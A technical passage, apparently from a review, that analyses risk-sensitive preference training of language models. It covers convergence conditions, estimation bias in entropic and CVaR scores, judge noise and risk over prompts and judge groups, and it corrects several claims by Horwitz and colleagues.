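The theorem allows λ̄ = β/2 as well, but μ_R is then zero and the bound doesn't shrink. Horwitz and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

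| Distortion eigenvalue λ̄ | Consequence for training |
|---|---|
| Zero or below | Convergence at least as fast as in the risk-neutral bound |
| Above zero, up to β/2 | Convergence, but with a weaker guarantee |
| Above β/2 | No guarantee, and cycling can return |

For example, at β = 0.1 and λ̄ = 0.03, μ_R is 0.04, so the guarantee allows about two and a half times as many steps as with no distortion.

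A negative λ̄ can help only in self-play. If the two players can change their policies separately, reversing one player's change reverses the sign of the distortion, so the worst case over both players is never negative. This matters for Theorem 1 because it is about pairs of policies. The self-play condition rules out a second policy that is a best reply to itself, but not two different policies that are best replies to each other. Horwitz and colleagues also give a two-player version, which supplies the uniqueness their Theorem 1 needs.

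### How strict is the condition?

For entropic risk with small τ, Horwitz and colleagues estimate λ̄ as τs²/4, where s is the largest gap between the expected win rates of two responses against the same opponent. In the four-response game, C's win rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.1 against an opponent that always gives A, so s is 0.8 and their estimate is 0.16τ.

This estimate is too low. For small τ, entropic risk is the mean minus τ/2 times the variance, and the variance is an average of squares minus the square of an average. Horwitz and colleagues' formula omits the contribution of the first term and gives that of the second the wrong sign. With both terms correct, shifting probability between B and C already gives 0.24τ. At β = 0.1, the condition λ̄ ≤ 0.05 then holds only up to about τ = 0.21, compared with 0.31 under their formula.

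Their bound for CVaR is

λ̄ ≤ (1 − α)G²/α,

where G is the largest range of win probabilities that any one response has. It falls to zero as α approaches 1. In the example G is 0.8, so at β = 0.1 the bound would guarantee convergence for α above about 0.93.

However, the bound fails if the policy gives some responses very rarely. Suppose α = 0.95 and the policy gives A 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. CVaR ignores the best 5% of match-ups. Making B slightly more common lowers C's score, because B usually beats C, but making C more common doesn't raise B's score, because CVaR ignores B's wins over C. This difference gives a λ̄ of at least 0.21, whereas the bound is 0.034. The same construction works for α arbitrarily close to 1 if the rare responses are rare enough, and λ̄ never falls below 0.2. At β = 0.1, no α below 1 meets the condition in this game.

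Training can still converge when the condition fails. At the τ = 10 equilibrium in the table, the distortion in the direction of the cycle is 0.40, eight times the limit, and λ̄ is larger still because it covers all policies. The equilibrium is nonetheless unique, and strong risk aversion makes self-play more stable in this example. Even full replies converge to the equilibrium, whereas they spiral outwards in the risk-neutral game.

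Part of the gap comes from a loose inequality. Since Δ sums to zero, the two KL divergences together are at least 2ΣΔ(y)², so a self-play equilibrium is unique whenever λ̄ is below 2β, four times the published limit. The rest comes from using the worst case over all policies, including many that never arise in training. Horwitz and colleagues describe β/2 as a fundamental boundary beyond which they expect fast convergence and their statistical guarantees to fail together. The example contradicts this for convergence, showing that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

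Self-play does fail when β is small. With τ still at 10 and β reduced to 0.01, the equilibrium that treats A, B and C alike now gives D 97%, but self-play can't converge to it. Under strong risk aversion, a response's score depends almost entirely on the response that usually beats it. A's score therefore rises when C becomes less common, but barely rises when B becomes more common. Small imbalances among A, B and C then grow as they rotate, and the policy spirals away from the equilibrium. Neither smaller steps nor extragradient prevents this. At τ = 10, the equilibrium becomes unstable when β falls below roughly 0.03.

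At β = 0.01, there is also an asymmetric equilibrium in which one player uses the uniform policy and the other gives D practically every time. D is the best reply to the uniform policy because it scores 0.5, while the other responses score 0.235. Against an opponent that always gives D, every response scores 0.5, so the best reply is the uniform policy. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't hold for every positive β without its uniqueness assumption, and self-play can't represent this equilibrium because it forces both players to use the same policy.

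Risk seeking can also produce several symmetric equilibria. For example, if D instead beats each of A, B and C with probability 0.6, and τ = −10 and β = 0.01, one equilibrium gives D more than 99.9% of the time. In another, D almost never appears, because A, B and C each score 0.79 against an even mix of the three, while D scores only 0.60. Self-play from the uniform reference policy moves towards this second equilibrium, although a policy that always gave D would beat the equilibrium policy 60% of the time. The risk-neutral game has only the first equilibrium. Developers who use a risk-seeking objective with a weak KL penalty could therefore end up with a policy that loses to an available alternative, and the result could depend on where training started.

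### Players with different attitudes to risk

Lemma 1 requires both players to use the same risk measure. If they don't, they no longer have the same best replies, and a single policy can't represent both. In the original four-response game with β = 0.1, suppose the first player uses τ = 10 and the second τ = −10. The equilibrium equations become

d₁/a₁ = d₂ + 55.6a₂ and a₂/d₂ = d₁ + 55.6a₁.

In the solution, the risk-averse player gives D 85.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% in self-play with the same τ. It becomes more cautious because its opponent is more erratic than itself. The risk-seeking player gives D 8.4% of the time, compared with 1.8% in self-play, because it finds fewer lopsided contests to exploit. This equilibrium is unique because |τ|β is 1 for both players.

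Horwitz and colleagues suggest matching an optimistic player with a pessimistic one, and note that training must then update both policies. However, their printed two-player formula has −R(P(Y′ beats a)) for the second player, whereas Lemma 1 has R(−P(Y′ beats a)). Moving the minus sign outside turns a risk-averse measure into its risk-seeking counterpart. Implementing the printed formula with τ = 10 for both players would therefore produce the 85.0% and 8.4% policies instead of two copies of the 68.5% one.

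One policy may also not be enough if the judge's probabilities for the two orders of a pair don't sum to 1. This can happen when a judge model favours whichever response comes first. Averaging its probabilities over both orders makes them sum to 1, so Lemma 1 holds again.

Research on risk-averse equilibria predates language-model training, and it gives other reasons not to assume that a well-behaved game stays so. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games*, construct a game in which two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂. Player i's cost is

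c + a xᵢ² + a x₁x₂ − ab xᵢ + (4a/3d) x₁x₂ ξᵢ,

where a, b, c and d are constants, with a and d positive, and ξᵢ is random noise, uniform between 0 and d. On average, the total coefficient of x₁x₂ is 5a/3, and the only equilibrium has both players choose 3b/11. If they instead minimise the average of their worst 50% of costs, the coefficient rises to 2a. Both players' conditions for an optimum then reduce to x₁ + x₂ = b/2, so every point on that line is an equilibrium.

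Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the uncertain part of each player's cost doesn't depend on what the others do. By translation invariance, the risk adjustment then affects only a player's own term, and the game remains strongly monotone at every CVaR level, even if the players' levels differ. That assumption can't hold in a preference game with risk over opponents, because all the uncertainty comes from the opponent's random choice of response.

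Wang and colleagues also review earlier definitions of a risk-averse equilibrium. In one, players maximise their chance of getting the highest reward. Another uses the mean and variance of the payoff and comes with a proof that an equilibrium exists, but no proof that its learning method finds it.

Horwitz and colleagues use the risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium, a concept from Mazumdar and colleagues (2025) and Gonzales and colleagues (2026). It combines a risk measure over the opponent's choices with the smooth response that the KL penalty produces. For preference learning, Horwitz and colleagues add the observation that the two players' win probabilities sum to 1. Together with translation invariance, this makes the game symmetric and allows training with a single policy.

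## Can the risk be estimated from a few sampled comparisons?

The scores so far require a response's win probability against every opponent. For a language model, a developer can only sample m opposing responses, get a win probability for each from a judge, and compute a score from those m numbers. A small m adds noise to the expected win rate, entropic risk and CVaR. It also makes entropic risk and CVaR too high on average, but it doesn't bias the expected win rate.

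### Why the score comes out too high

The average of m sampled win probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the expected win rate, meaning that its expected value equals that win rate, for any m, even m = 1. The gradient of the squared loss is linear in the scores, so the estimate's errors average out over many updates. For the same reason, training with a biased estimate against fixed opponents converges to the policy for the estimate's expected value, not for the true score.

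The usual estimate of a risk measure, the plug-in estimate, treats the m sampled opponents as the whole distribution. For entropic risk it is

−(1/τ) log[ (1/m) Σ exp(−τXᵢ) ].

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but −log is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the expected estimate is above the true value. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) makes the same argument for losses, where the plug-in estimate understates the risk. The CVaR estimate is also biased upward, because its formula takes a maximum over the threshold b, and the expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values. The best b on a sample fits that sample's noise.

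With m = 1, every plug-in estimate is the one sampled win probability, and its expectation is the expected win rate. A developer who samples a single opponent per score therefore trains a risk-neutral policy, whatever τ or α is. The table shows how the estimate for G approaches its true score as m grows. G's win probability is 0.95 half the time and 0.35 the other half, and its rival S always scores 0.60. The policies use β = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

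| Opponents sampled | Entropic, τ = 10: expected estimate | Probability of G | CVaR, α = 0.5: expected estimate | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 62.2% | 0.650 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 0.535 | 34.2% | 0.500 | 26.9% |
| 4 | 0.455 | 19.0% | 0.463 | 20.2% |
| 8 | 0.428 | 15.2% | 0.432 | 15.7% |
| True score | 0.419 | 14.1% | 0.350 | 7.6% |

CVaR converges slowly here because α = 0.5 falls on the boundary between the two types of opponent. When a sample has too few of the harder type, the tail includes some easy contests, and the bias shrinks only as 1/√m. If win probabilities are instead uniformly distributed over a range of width d, and αm is a whole number, the bias is (1 − α)d/(2(m + 1)), which is of order 1/m.

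Risk-seeking measures have the opposite bias, so their scores come out too low. In both cases, small samples pull the score towards the mean.

### The size of the entropic bias

Let Z = exp(−τX), with mean q, and let q̂ be the average of Z over the m sampled opponents. The plug-in estimate is h(q̂), where h(q) = −(1/τ) log q. Expanding around q gives

h(q̂) ≈ h(q) + h′(q)(q̂ − q) + ½h″(q)(q̂ − q)².

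The middle term has expectation zero. The expectation of (q̂ − q)² is Var(Z)/m, and h″(q) = 1/(τq²), so

bias ≈ Var(Z) / (2τmq²).

For G at τ = 10 and m = 8, this gives 0.006, while the exact bias is 0.009.

The approximation is much worse when the risk comes from rare opponents. Suppose a response has a win probability of 0.9 against 95% of opponents and 0.1 against the other 5%. At τ = 10, its true score is 0.399. About two-thirds of samples of eight opponents include none from the hard 5%, and each of those samples gives a score of 0.9. The expected estimate is therefore 0.696, a bias of 0.297, whereas the approximation gives a bias of 0.117.

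Sadana and colleagues find the same difficulty in an insurance example with losses from a gamma distribution. With 500 observations, highly risk-averse insurers still substantially underestimated their risk over 10,000 repetitions. Win probabilities are easier to handle because they are bounded, but a sample of eight is far smaller than 500.

Horwitz and colleagues bound the leading term of the entropic bias by (e^τ − 1)²/(8τm). At τ = 10 and m = 8, this bound is about 760,000, which is uninformative for a score between 0 and 1. A simpler and more useful bound follows from the fact that the plug-in estimate never exceeds the sample average. The bias is therefore at most the gap between the mean and the true score, which is 0.231 for G.

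Bias in the estimated scores affects the policy only if it differs between responses. If preferences are additive and every response is compared with the same sampled opponents, translation invariance gives every score the same error, which cancels. Sharing opponents is therefore worthwhile even when it saves no computation.

### One opponent in the tail

With eight opponents, CVaR at α = 0.25 averages the two lowest win probabilities. At α = 0.125 or below, it uses only the lowest, so the estimates for α = 0.125 and α = 0.01 are identical.

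A single opponent can then decide the score. In the rare-opponent example, 28% of samples contain exactly one hard opponent. The score in those samples is 0.1, far below S, and replacing the hard opponent with an easy one raises it to 0.9, well above S. For heavy-tailed losses, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that changing one observation reverses which option has the better CVaR. Win probabilities have no heavy tails, but the effect is similar when the CVaR tail contains only one sampled opponent.

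The expected minimum of k draws avoids the bias altogether. For m ≥ k, take the lowest win probability in every possible set of k sampled opponents and average the results. Each set consists of k independent draws, so each minimum has the right expectation, and so does their average. In practice we can sort the win probabilities from lowest to highest and give the i-th one the weight

C(m − i, k − 1) / C(m, k),

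where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For m = 8 and k = 2, the weights run from 7/28 on the lowest down to 0 on the highest.

Aichele and colleagues study such fixed weightings of a sorted sample, known as L-estimators. They warn that an estimate of a coherent measure may not be coherent. The estimate here is coherent because its weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and never increase from the worst match-up to the best.

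When k = m = 8, all the weight falls on the lowest of the eight sampled win probabilities. This minimum is a biased estimate of CVaR at α = 0.125 but an unbiased estimate of the expected minimum of eight samples. For the response with rare hard opponents, CVaR is 0.58 and the expected minimum is 0.63. Horwitz and colleagues' runs with α = 0.125 and eight opponents therefore effectively train on the expected minimum.

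More generally, the expected value of a plug-in estimate with fixed m is a monotone, translation-invariant and concave measure. The bias therefore gives the developer a measure that is milder than intended but still coherent. That may be acceptable if the developer had no strong reason for choosing the exact α. It is a problem when the developer compares runs with different m, or when important failures are too rare to appear in the sample.

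### Does the threshold formula remove the bias from CVaR?

Horwitz and colleagues claim that the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which uses a threshold b, gives an unbiased estimate of CVaR. Whether this is true depends on how b is set during training.

If the threshold b is fixed before the opponents are sampled, the expression is an average plus a constant, so its expected value doesn't depend on the number of opponents. At the best threshold, that value is the CVaR (0.35 for G at α = 0.5), so the expression is an unbiased estimate of the CVaR even with one opponent.

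Optimising b on the same sample gives the plug-in estimate again, with an expected score of 0.432 for G at m = 8. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) describes this estimate as biased but consistent, meaning it converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) traces a similar bias in CVaR gradients to the sample quantile.

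Horwitz and colleagues describe the threshold b as an extra variable that they optimise jointly with the policy. In their proof, however, they choose b to optimise the sampled objective, and they acknowledge in a footnote a bias of order 1/m for smooth distributions. Their claim of zero bias holds at the true optimal threshold, which is unknown during training.

The threshold b could be trained separately, but any value other than the best one makes the expected score too low. With b = 1, for example, G scores 0.30. The best threshold also differs between responses and prompts, so a language model would need a second network to predict it. In self-play, the best threshold would also change as the policy changed.

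Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold in their games from all past samples of the random noise, recomputing each cost at the players' current actions. This works because the noise distribution never changes. Developers could do the same against a fixed opponent model. In self-play, older samples come from earlier policies, so pooling them would add another error. Wang and colleagues also assume a minimum probability density across the range of costs, which excludes cases like G, where no outcomes fall between 0.35 and 0.95.

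### Tracking the bias and subtracting it

Horwitz and colleagues propose a correction for self-play. Let θ be the policy's logits. Each extragradient step uses an estimate of

F(θ) = β(θ − θ_ref) − R(π_θ),

where R(π_θ) is the vector of risk-adjusted win rates against the current policy. F is zero at the equilibrium, up to a constant added to all logits. Their bound on the squared error after T steps has three parts. Here η is the step size, μ_R is the monotonicity constant from the convergence theorem, Ω is the size of the region searched, and B and V bound the bias and variance of the estimated F.

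| Part of the bound | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − ημ_R)ᵀ × initial squared error | Unfinished training | More steps |
| 4ΩB/μ_R | Bias | More opponents per step |
| 6η(B² + V)/μ_R | Mainly sampling noise | Smaller steps or more opponents |

More training doesn't reduce the second part. To remove it, the algorithm keeps a running estimate ξ of the bias, with one entry per response:

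1. Sample m opponents from the current policy, estimate F, and move the policy a small step η using F − ξ. Extragradient does this twice.
2. Estimate the bias from the opponents already sampled, using the formula with Var(Z).
3. Replace ξ with (1 − γ)ξ + γ × (new bias estimate), where γ is much larger than η.

Because ξ changes faster than the policy, it can track the bias as the policy changes. Horwitz and colleagues present this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the policy) moves and a follower (the bias estimate) responds.

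The remaining error comes from the lag of ξ (of order η/γ), the bias left by the approximate formula (of order 1/m²), noise in the bias estimate, and ordinary sampling noise. With suitable step sizes, Horwitz and colleagues give a total error of order 1/m^(3/2). This requires the lag to shrink as m grows, which is plausible because the bias being estimated is of order 1/m and so can't change much as the policy moves.

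The printed formula for the bias of F has the wrong sign. F subtracts the entropic score, so a score that is 0.009 too high makes the estimated F 0.009 too low. The bias is therefore negative, but the formula gives a positive value. Subtracting that value would roughly double the error instead of removing it.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the correction in a simulated Bradley–Terry game with entropic risk, not on a language model. With m = 15, the squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁴ without the correction and 2 × 10⁻⁶ with it, a 50-fold reduction (they report about 100-fold in the figure caption). The advantage nearly disappeared by m = 130, and the corrected version was slightly worse at the largest values of m, which went up to 500. The improvement suggests that the code uses the right sign.

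The error was small even without the correction. If the simulation measures error on the logits, as the theory does, 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a distance of about 0.01, or roughly a 1% change in odds. A Bradley–Terry game is also an easy test, because its preferences are nearly additive when responses are close in quality, which cancels much of the bias.

The correction can't make up for opponents that never appear in the sample. For G with eight opponents, the average correction is 0.0095, close to the bias of 0.0089. But in the rare-opponent example, the average correction is only 0.015, while the bias is 0.297. Two-thirds of the samples there show no variation, so their estimated bias is zero. Sadana and colleagues have the same problem with the bootstrap, which estimates bias by resampling the data. They get better results by first fitting a distribution designed to represent the unseen tail.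 Eight opponents would provide little data to fit, but a developer could pool win probabilities across many responses.

Subtracting a bias estimate can also make the score non-monotonic. In a sample with one hard opponent and seven easy ones, lowering the win probability against one easy opponent from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the corrected score by about 0.0001. This is harmless here, but Aichele and colleagues warn about this kind of defect.

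Keeping one entry of ξ per response is feasible in a small game but not for a language model, which rarely produces the same long response twice. Instead, one can subtract the estimated bias directly from each score. The average correction is the same, but each correction is noisier without the running average.

### How much preference data is enough?

Sampling more opponents doesn't help if the preference model is wrong. Horwitz and colleagues therefore also bound the error from learning preferences from n recorded comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, up to constants,

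KL(π\* ‖ π̂) ≲ M² log(N/δ) / (μ_R² n),

where π\* is the true equilibrium, π̂ is the one computed from the data and N is the number of possible responses. M is the largest factor by which the adversary in the dual form can increase an opponent's share. A KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the error in the policy's probabilities falls as 1/√n.

For CVaR, M is 1/α, where α is the share of outcomes in the tail, so the resulting factor is 1/α², or 64 at α = 0.125. Horwitz and colleagues write the factor as 1/(1 − α)² because their appendix on estimation uses α for the share of outcomes outside the tail. Substituting 0.125 into their formula without converting it would give 1.3, which would wrongly imply that extreme risk aversion requires almost no extra data.

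For entropic risk, the printed factor is e^(4τ), which is about 55 at τ = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at τ = 10. A factor of e^(2τ) is enough for the general bound, since exp(−τX) can vary by a factor of at most e^τ, but this is still 5 × 10⁸ at τ = 10. The actual value of M² can be far smaller. For G at τ = 10, it is about 4, because the adversary only doubles the harder type's share.

The bound doesn't establish that risk-sensitive training of a language model is data-efficient. In their discussion of future work, Horwitz and colleagues say their analysis has a factor of N³, which the short form of the theorem omits. With only 1,000 possible responses, this factor is a billion. The bound also requires μ_R to be positive, and strong risk aversion can violate this condition.

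A simpler stability result shows how errors in the scores affect a self-play policy. Let π̃ be an equilibrium for slightly wrong scores, and let e be the size of the score errors at π̃ (the root of their summed squares). Repeating the uniqueness argument for the equilibrium with this extra term gives

‖π − π̃‖ ≤ e / (2β − λ̄),

as long as the distortion eigenvalue λ̄ is below 2β. At β = 0.1 and λ̄ = 0.03, an error of 0.01 in one score can move the policy by at most 0.059. Horwitz and colleagues state a similar bound for the logits and use it to limit how much one changed comparison can affect the policy. For deep preference models, they expect the resulting gap between training and population loss to shrink only as 1/√n.

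### When judge noise looks like risk

Everything above assumes that the judge outputs the true preference probability for each pair. If a developer uses votes instead, disagreement between voters adds variation to the win probabilities, and a risk measure can't separate this variation from variation between opponents.

Suppose we estimate P for each opponent as the share of r independent votes that y wins. S has the same true win probability, 0.60, against everyone, but its estimates vary. With many opponents, its entropic score becomes

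−(r/τ) log[ 0.4 + 0.6 exp(−τ/r) ].

The table gives the scores at τ = 10 and the resulting policy at β = 0.1.

| Votes per opponent | Score of S | Score of G | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 53.3% |
| 4 | 0.320 | 0.224 | 27.7% |
| 16 | 0.523 | 0.353 | 15.5% |
| True probabilities | 0.600 | 0.419 | 14.1% |

With one vote per opponent, the risk-averse objective wrongly ranks G above S, as it did on recorded verdicts. With four votes it ranks them correctly, but it still lowers S's score by 0.28 because it treats noise in the votes as risk. The policy improves faster than the scores because the noise lowers the scores of both responses. More opponents wouldn't help, since the table already assumes an unlimited number.

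*Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) studies the same nested structure, in which an outer sample is used to compute a risk measure and an inner sample to estimate each outcome. When the two sample sizes grow in proportion, the bias of its CVaR gradient estimate falls as one over the square root of the outer sample size. In preference training, a judging budget must therefore be split between more opponents and more votes on each.

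For mild risk aversion, two votes per opponent are enough to remove the bias from voting noise, because entropic risk is then close to the mean of P minus τ/2 times its variance. The product of two independent votes against the same opponent has expectation P², so its average over opponents estimates E[P²], which cannot be estimated from one vote per opponent. The product of votes against two different, independently drawn opponents estimates E[P]². The difference between these two estimates is an unbiased estimate of the variance between opponents. Its expected value is 0.5125 − 0.4225 = 0.09 for G and 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 for S.

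The votes must come from independently drawn judges, because asking one judge model repeatedly measures the randomness in its answers, not the disagreement among the people it represents.

A preference model that outputs probabilities avoids the voting noise, but it must both be calibrated and distinguish between opponents with different chances of winning. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs to which it assigns 0.7, the first response wins 70% of the time. A model that doesn't distinguish G's two types of opponent could assign 0.65 to both and be perfectly calibrated on those contests, but its outputs would show none of the risk.

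Single votes vary more than the true probabilities, and the predictions of a calibrated but coarse model vary less. For entropic risk, CVaR and the expected minimum, the true score therefore lies between the scores computed from these two sources. For G at τ = 10, single votes give 0.105, the calibrated model gives 0.65, and the true score is 0.419. A developer can narrow the range by adding votes or by making the model better at distinguishing between opponents.

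No such limits apply when the judge makes systematic errors, such as preferring long answers. Horwitz and colleagues leave open how these errors affect the equilibrium and whether a risk-sensitive policy could compensate for them.

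## What changes if the risk is placed on prompts, judges or tokens instead?

Opponents are only one of the things that the training loss averages over. It also averages the squared error over prompts and over pairs of responses, and every win probability in it is already an average over judges. Horwitz and colleagues write a general loss in which a risk measure can replace any of these four averages. If P_g(y beats y′) is the win probability among judges in group g, the score of a response becomes

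R_y = R_judges[ R_opponents[ P_g(y beats Y′) ] ],

and the loss becomes

R_prompts[ R_pairs[ ( a(y) − a(y′) − (R_y − R_y′)/β )² ] ].

The two inner measures change the target scores that the policy has to match. The two outer measures change only how much each error counts, which makes no difference if the policy can bring every error to zero.

| What varies | Position in the loss | Effect on the target policy |
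|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Inside the score | Changes it |
| Judge groups | Inside the score | Changes it |
| Prompts | Outside the squared error | None, if the model can fit every prompt separately |
| Pairs of responses | Outside the squared error | None, if the model can fit every pair and the scores are exact |

The outer measures apply to an error, so risk aversion there means focusing on the upper tail, where the errors are largest. A developer who reused the score's lower-tail CVaR at α = 0.5 would get a loss of zero once the model fitted half of the prompts, however large the errors on the other half.

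### Prompts and pairs

Horwitz and colleagues say that prompt risk leaves the target for each prompt unchanged and affects only which prompts training prioritises. This is correct in their analysis, where the policy has a free logit for every response to every prompt. A real network shares parameters across prompts, so the weight given to each prompt also affects what the network learns to do on the others.

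Suppose a model has to use the same odds between a detailed and a short answer on two kinds of prompt. The detailed answer's expected win rate is ten points higher on the first kind, which makes up 80% of prompts, and ten points lower on the second. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the target log-odds are +1 and −1, so a model that could separate the two kinds would give the detailed answer 73% of the time on the first and 27% on the second. With the same odds on both kinds, minimising the average error gives log-odds of 0.6, or 65% detailed answers. Minimising the average of the worst half of errors gives 55%, and minimising the worst error gives 50%.

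Prompt risk in this form applies to the distance between the policy and its target, so a prompt counts as solved if the policy matches the target there, even if the model loses most of its pairwise comparisons on that prompt. It picks out prompts that the model has not yet learned, which may not be the ones on which the model serves users badly.

The same reasoning applies to the pair sampler, except that exact scores matter more. If training uses single recorded verdicts, as ordinary IPO does, no policy can bring every error to zero, because judges disagree about the same pair. Suppose 80% of judges prefer y to y′. The average IPO loss is lowest when β(a(y) − a(y′)) is 0.3. If we minimise the average of the worst half of the losses (α = 0.5), the dissenting 20% of verdicts make up 40% of that half, and the optimum falls to 0.1. At α = 0.2 or below, the optimum is zero, so the policy learns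 no preference between y and y′ despite the four-to-one majority. Risk aversion over recorded pairs therefore mostly has the same effect as a larger β.

Horwitz and colleagues also describe a version that applies risk to performance instead of error. They sort prompts into safety categories e and maximise

−(1/τ) log Σ p(e) exp(−τ Z_e),

where p(e) is the share of category e in training and Z_e is the policy's win rate there, less its own KL penalty and plus its opponent's. They imagine a training mix of 60% safe prompts and 20%, 15% and 5% at rising levels of severity, which becomes 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% after release. CVaR over categories would guard against that shift only at α = 0.25 or below, because the share of the most severe category quadruples.

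In self-play, this objective leaves the adversary's category weights at p(e), apart from sampling noise. A policy wins exactly half its contests with itself in every category, and the two KL terms cancel, so every Z_e is 1/2 and shifting weight between categories gives the adversary no advantage. The method therefore needs a fixed opponent to have any effect. Even with one, a model that could fit each category separately would end up with the same policy as before, since raising one Z_e would not lower the others.

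### Judges

A risk objective over opponents can't detect a response that divides judges, because it uses win rates averaged over the judges. Suppose two equally large groups of judges compare responses with two equally common types of opponent. S wins 60% of the time in every case. G, as before, beats the first type 95% of the time and the second 35% of the time, with both groups of judges. A new response J wins 95% of the time with the first group and 35% with the second, whichever opponent it faces. G and J both have an expected win rate of 65%.

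| Score | S | G | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over opponents, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| CVaR over judge groups, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, opponent risk gives J 60% of the probability and G 3%. Judge risk reverses these figures. The policy trained on the mean gives J 38%, so a developer who wants to avoid answers that half the public dislikes would make things worse by using opponent risk.

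Judge risk needs verdicts labelled by group, and the smallest groups have the fewest. With few verdicts, a group's estimate can be low through sampling noise alone. Suppose ten groups all prefer a response exactly half the time and each supplies 100 verdicts. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be about 0.077 too low, which at β = 0.1 cuts the response's weight by more than half, even though the groups do not differ in how often they prefer it.

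In self-play, judge risk can also lock in whichever response is already common. Let the first group prefer y to z with probability 0.9 and the second prefer z to y with probability 0.9. On average the two responses are equal, and the risk-neutral policy gives each half the probability. Under a worst-group score, each response scores 0.5 against a copy of itself but only 0.1 against the other. If p is the probability of y and the reference is uniform, the equilibrium condition is

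log[p/(1 − p)] = (0.8p − 0.4)/β.

At β = 0.1 this has three solutions: 0.5, about 0.98 and about 0.02. Self-play moves away from the even split, so a small initial lead for y ends with y at 98%. This happens because the common response is mostly compared with copies of itself, while the rare one is mostly compared with a rival that one group strongly prefers. Translation invariance still makes the game symmetric, as in Lemma 1, but the equilibrium is no longer unique. The distortion eigenvalue here is 0.4, and the even split is the only solution when β is at least 0.2. Training against a fixed set of opponents avoids the problem.

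### The order of averaging and risk

A developer who cares about both opponents and judges has to decide which to deal with first. Horwitz and colleagues give both orders and point out that risk measures do not generally commute. Their claim that the two orders agree whenever one of the measures is a plain average is wrong, as a fourth response, K, shows. With the first group of judges, K beats the first type of opponent 95% of the time and the second 35% of the time. With the second group, these figures are reversed.

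| Rule | G | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over judges, then take the worse opponent type | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Take the worse opponent type within each group, then average over groups | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Average over opponents, then take the worse group | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Take the worse group for each opponent type, then average over types | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first two rules apply the same average and the same risk measure in opposite orders, yet K scores 0.65 under one and 0.35 under the other. At β = 0.1, this difference changes K's weight by a factor of 20. Because the risk measure is concave, averaging first never gives a lower score, as it smooths out variation before the risk measure is applied.

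The order does not matter when both measures are averages or both are worst cases. It also does not matter for two entropic measures with the same τ if judges and opponents vary independently, because the outer measure's exponential cancels the inner measure's logarithm and leaves a single average of exp(−τP) over judges and opponents. If the values of τ differ, the order matters.

Averaging over opponents within each group and then applying the risk measure across groups makes sense if the concern is that some people get worse service overall. J does badly by this rule, but K does not, because all groups like K about equally overall. Averaging over judges first is better if the concern is a particular rival system that most people would prefer.

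### Training for the worst-off group

Taking only the worst group's score is the extreme case of judge risk, and versions of it predate preference games. Horwitz and colleagues connect their category objective to work by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) and to group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO; Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which trains for the group with the highest loss. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) brought group robustness to preference training to protect minority groups. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DARC* that this approach relies on access to the group structure.

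Max-min training scores the whole policy instead of each response. If w_g(y) is the expected win rate of y among judges in group g, it maximises

min over g of Σ π(y) w_g(y), minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This allows hedging between responses, as it did with G and H. If the policy can choose among S, J and J's mirror image (which the second group likes and the first doesn't), max-min training mostly mixes J and its mirror image, whereas scoring each response by its worst group favours S. Hedging is harder to defend here than across opponents, because both groups do equally well on average only because everyone regularly gets answers that their own group dislikes. A model that could tell which group a user belonged to would do better than one trained under either rule.

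The result also depends on whether "worst" refers to a win rate or a training loss. Suppose both groups prefer y to y′, one by 90 to 10 and the other by 60 to 40. The average logistic loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.75. Near that prediction, the second group's loss is higher because its members disagree more, so worst-group training fits the second group alone and predicts 0.6. Under DPO, the policy then moves only 37% as far towards y as it would with the average loss, although moving further would raise its win rate with both groups. A worst-group loss can therefore favour the group whose members disagree most over the group that the model serves worst.

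Zou and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence on risk over judges, using a method that chooses among finished responses without any training. They generate a fixed set of candidates for each prompt, collect satisfaction ratings for each candidate from several people, and choose the candidate with the highest entropic value across raters. A second version picks the candidate with the least spread among those whose entropic value is within a small margin ε of the best. They use the MT-Bench prompts, with one set of raters for choosing responses and another for evaluating them.

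| Prompts | Selection rule | Mean rating | Spread among raters | Average over the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| | Entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| | Entropic value, then least spread | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| The 20% with most disagreement | Highest mean | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| | Entropic value | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| | Entropic value, then least spread | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

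If the true means were known, no rule could get higher mean ratings than picking the candidate with the highest mean. The baseline must therefore have been choosing candidates whose scores were too high by chance or through errors in the scorer. Penalising spread corrects some of those errors, since the mean of a divisive candidate is harder to estimate from a few raters. Zou and colleagues derive a lower confidence bound for this purpose, in which the penalty is proportional to the spread and shrinks as the number of raters grows, whereas an entropic penalty doesn't shrink. Their results therefore support caution with few raters, but they don't measure how much people would gain from a rule that avoided disagreement for its own sake.

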